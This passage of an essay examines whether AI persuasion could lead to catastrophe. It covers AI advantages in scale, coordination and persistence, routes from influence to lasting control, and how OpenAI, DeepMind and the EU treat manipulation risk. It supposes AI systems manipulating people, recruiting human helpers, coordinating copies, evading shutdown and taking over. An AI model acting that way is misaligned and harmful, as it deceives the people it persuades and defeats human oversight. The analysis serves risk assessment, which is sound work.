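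*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a version of this objection from a friend of the writer, who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", so somebody has usually already taken any power that is easy to take. The friend adds that people adapt to new tricks, while a computer with a security hole stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions an evolutionary version, which holds that there shouldn't be easy ways for someone we don't trust to manipulate us. This resembles Mercier's case for open vigilance. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspects that evolution has made humans especially good at persuasion, and so expects AI to surpass us at it much later than at mathematics. AI's victory over elite debaters counts against that expectation, although those conversations were short and the participants had little to lose.

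The post replies that some manipulators, such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, have gained control of large countries. It adds that an AI system could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into whichever of them made progress. But these men relied on parties, soldiers and a crisis as well as on influence that takes little computation. The post partly accepts this, noting that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, but argues that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to create one.

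Another possible answer to the objection is that human manipulators have had little motive to destroy humanity. They have to live with the results, and most want money or status, so their not having done it is little evidence that they couldn't. This answer is weaker for world domination, which some people have wanted.

The objection does show that manipulation that takes little computation isn't enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. Whether AI systems could cause one without predicting people exactly depends on what other advantages they would have. Four possible advantages are low cost, large numbers, coordination and persistence.

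AI's cost advantage in persuasion is smaller than the price of generating a message suggests, because a persuader still has to pay to reach people. It would be far larger for a system that people already talk to every day.

The number of copies makes a bigger difference. Three hundred million copies could hold a 14-minute conversation with each of the world's 8 billion people in a little over six hours, if everyone agreed to listen. No human manipulator has been able to give personal attention to more than a tiny share of the population. But the copies would compete with each other for people's limited attention, and their targets could use AI too. Costello and colleagues have shown that a chatbot can argue people out of conspiracy theories, and another could presumably warn its user about a suspicious offer.

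Karnofsky doubts that such defenders would restore the balance, because if AI systems share aims that differ from ours, those working for the defenders might join the other side. Christiano similarly worries that automated defenders, needed because humans can't catch manipulators that outthink them, may start to seek influence too. Both replies depend on developers failing to make most AI systems trustworthy. Whether they fail is a matter of how they train AI, and measuring how persuasive it is can't settle that.

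Coordination may be the most important difference between AI and human manipulators. Human conspiracies tend to fail because members talk. If each of 50 conspirators has a 1% chance per year of revealing the plan, the group has about a 61% chance of keeping its secret for one year and an 8% chance of keeping it for five. Copies of one model might have the same aims and no reason to betray each other, but Karnofsky assumes this in his argument. Identical copies would also share the same weaknesses, so if investigators learned to recognise the plan in one copy, they could look for it in all the others.

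An AI system could also help humans coordinate. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines several talented people becoming attached to a system that is likeable but not necessarily clever. They might trust each other because they all trust the system, and start working on its behalf without being asked. Users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that attached users would take personal risks or break the law for a model.

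Persistence is the most doubtful of the four advantages. An AI system doesn't age or get discouraged, but a commercial model may be out of service within a year or two. A 20-year plan would need either successors that share the model's aims or stolen copies that somebody keeps running.

### From influence to power

Influence over people is useful to an AI system only if it gets them to do something that gives the system lasting control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom's example is humans, who came to dominate other species after a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis answers that the much larger increase before humans did not lead to such dominance. He asks whether a superintelligence might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse.

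People can also change the rules when one player becomes too successful. In the reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one member worried that an AI might win most of the world's wealth by trading shares. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets first, and people would go back to signing paper contracts on the trading floor. A system that won every election by persuasion might provoke a similar reaction, if people realised what was happening.

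A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a very persuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to run power stations and make chips. Such an AI would need millions of people to keep cooperating, which is far harder to get than a single click. Someone else replies that the AI would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could run the economy, and then take over.

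That reply is plausible, but people may build the robots without any persuasion. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems in charge of vehicles, factories and perhaps weapons because it is profitable. Humans would then have given AI most of its power, and his AIs would need allies mainly to avoid being shut down. Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that researchers pay too little attention to cases where humanity responds very badly to the danger. An AI system would have less need to manipulate people in such cases. One of the paper's examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed a training signal, so that while the team was asleep, a model learned to write the most explicit text it could.

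Manipulation matters most while AI systems are capable enough to seek human help and humans can still switch them off. Later, if people have handed over enough control, the ability to persuade them may hardly matter.

### How developers classify the risk

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The highest of the framework's four levels for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Most of the scenarios above require much less. A system that could convince one person in 100,000 would fall far short of that level but could still recruit its hundred helpers.

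In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the framework. The revised version covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. Severe harm includes, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

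This is reasonable for a single persuasive conversation, whose effect usually fades, but it fits Christiano's account less well. A gradual loss of human influence would be hard to measure, so a company could overlook it until it was too late to undo. Rules about political campaigning restrict what customers do with a model, but they don't address a model that manipulates people for its own ends.

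Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind that assessment.

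As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A voluntary EU code of practice for the largest models lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. It found that AI-written content could change people's beliefs about as well as human writing in experiments, but that known real-world cases of AI manipulation were not yet widespread. Since then, AI has beaten expert persuaders in experiments, but there is still little evidence from outside the laboratory.

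A developer applying a threshold has to measure harm before it releases a model, but it can't ethically test the model by seriously harming volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured small changes in beliefs and low-stakes decisions, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also counted manipulative cues, since manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Results differed between Britain, the United States and India, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

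Average effects like these help us judge whether a model could shift the opinions of a large population, but they are much less informative about a particular minister or the rare people who would agree to help a stranger. If one person in 100,000 would accept an offer, an experiment on 10,101 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.
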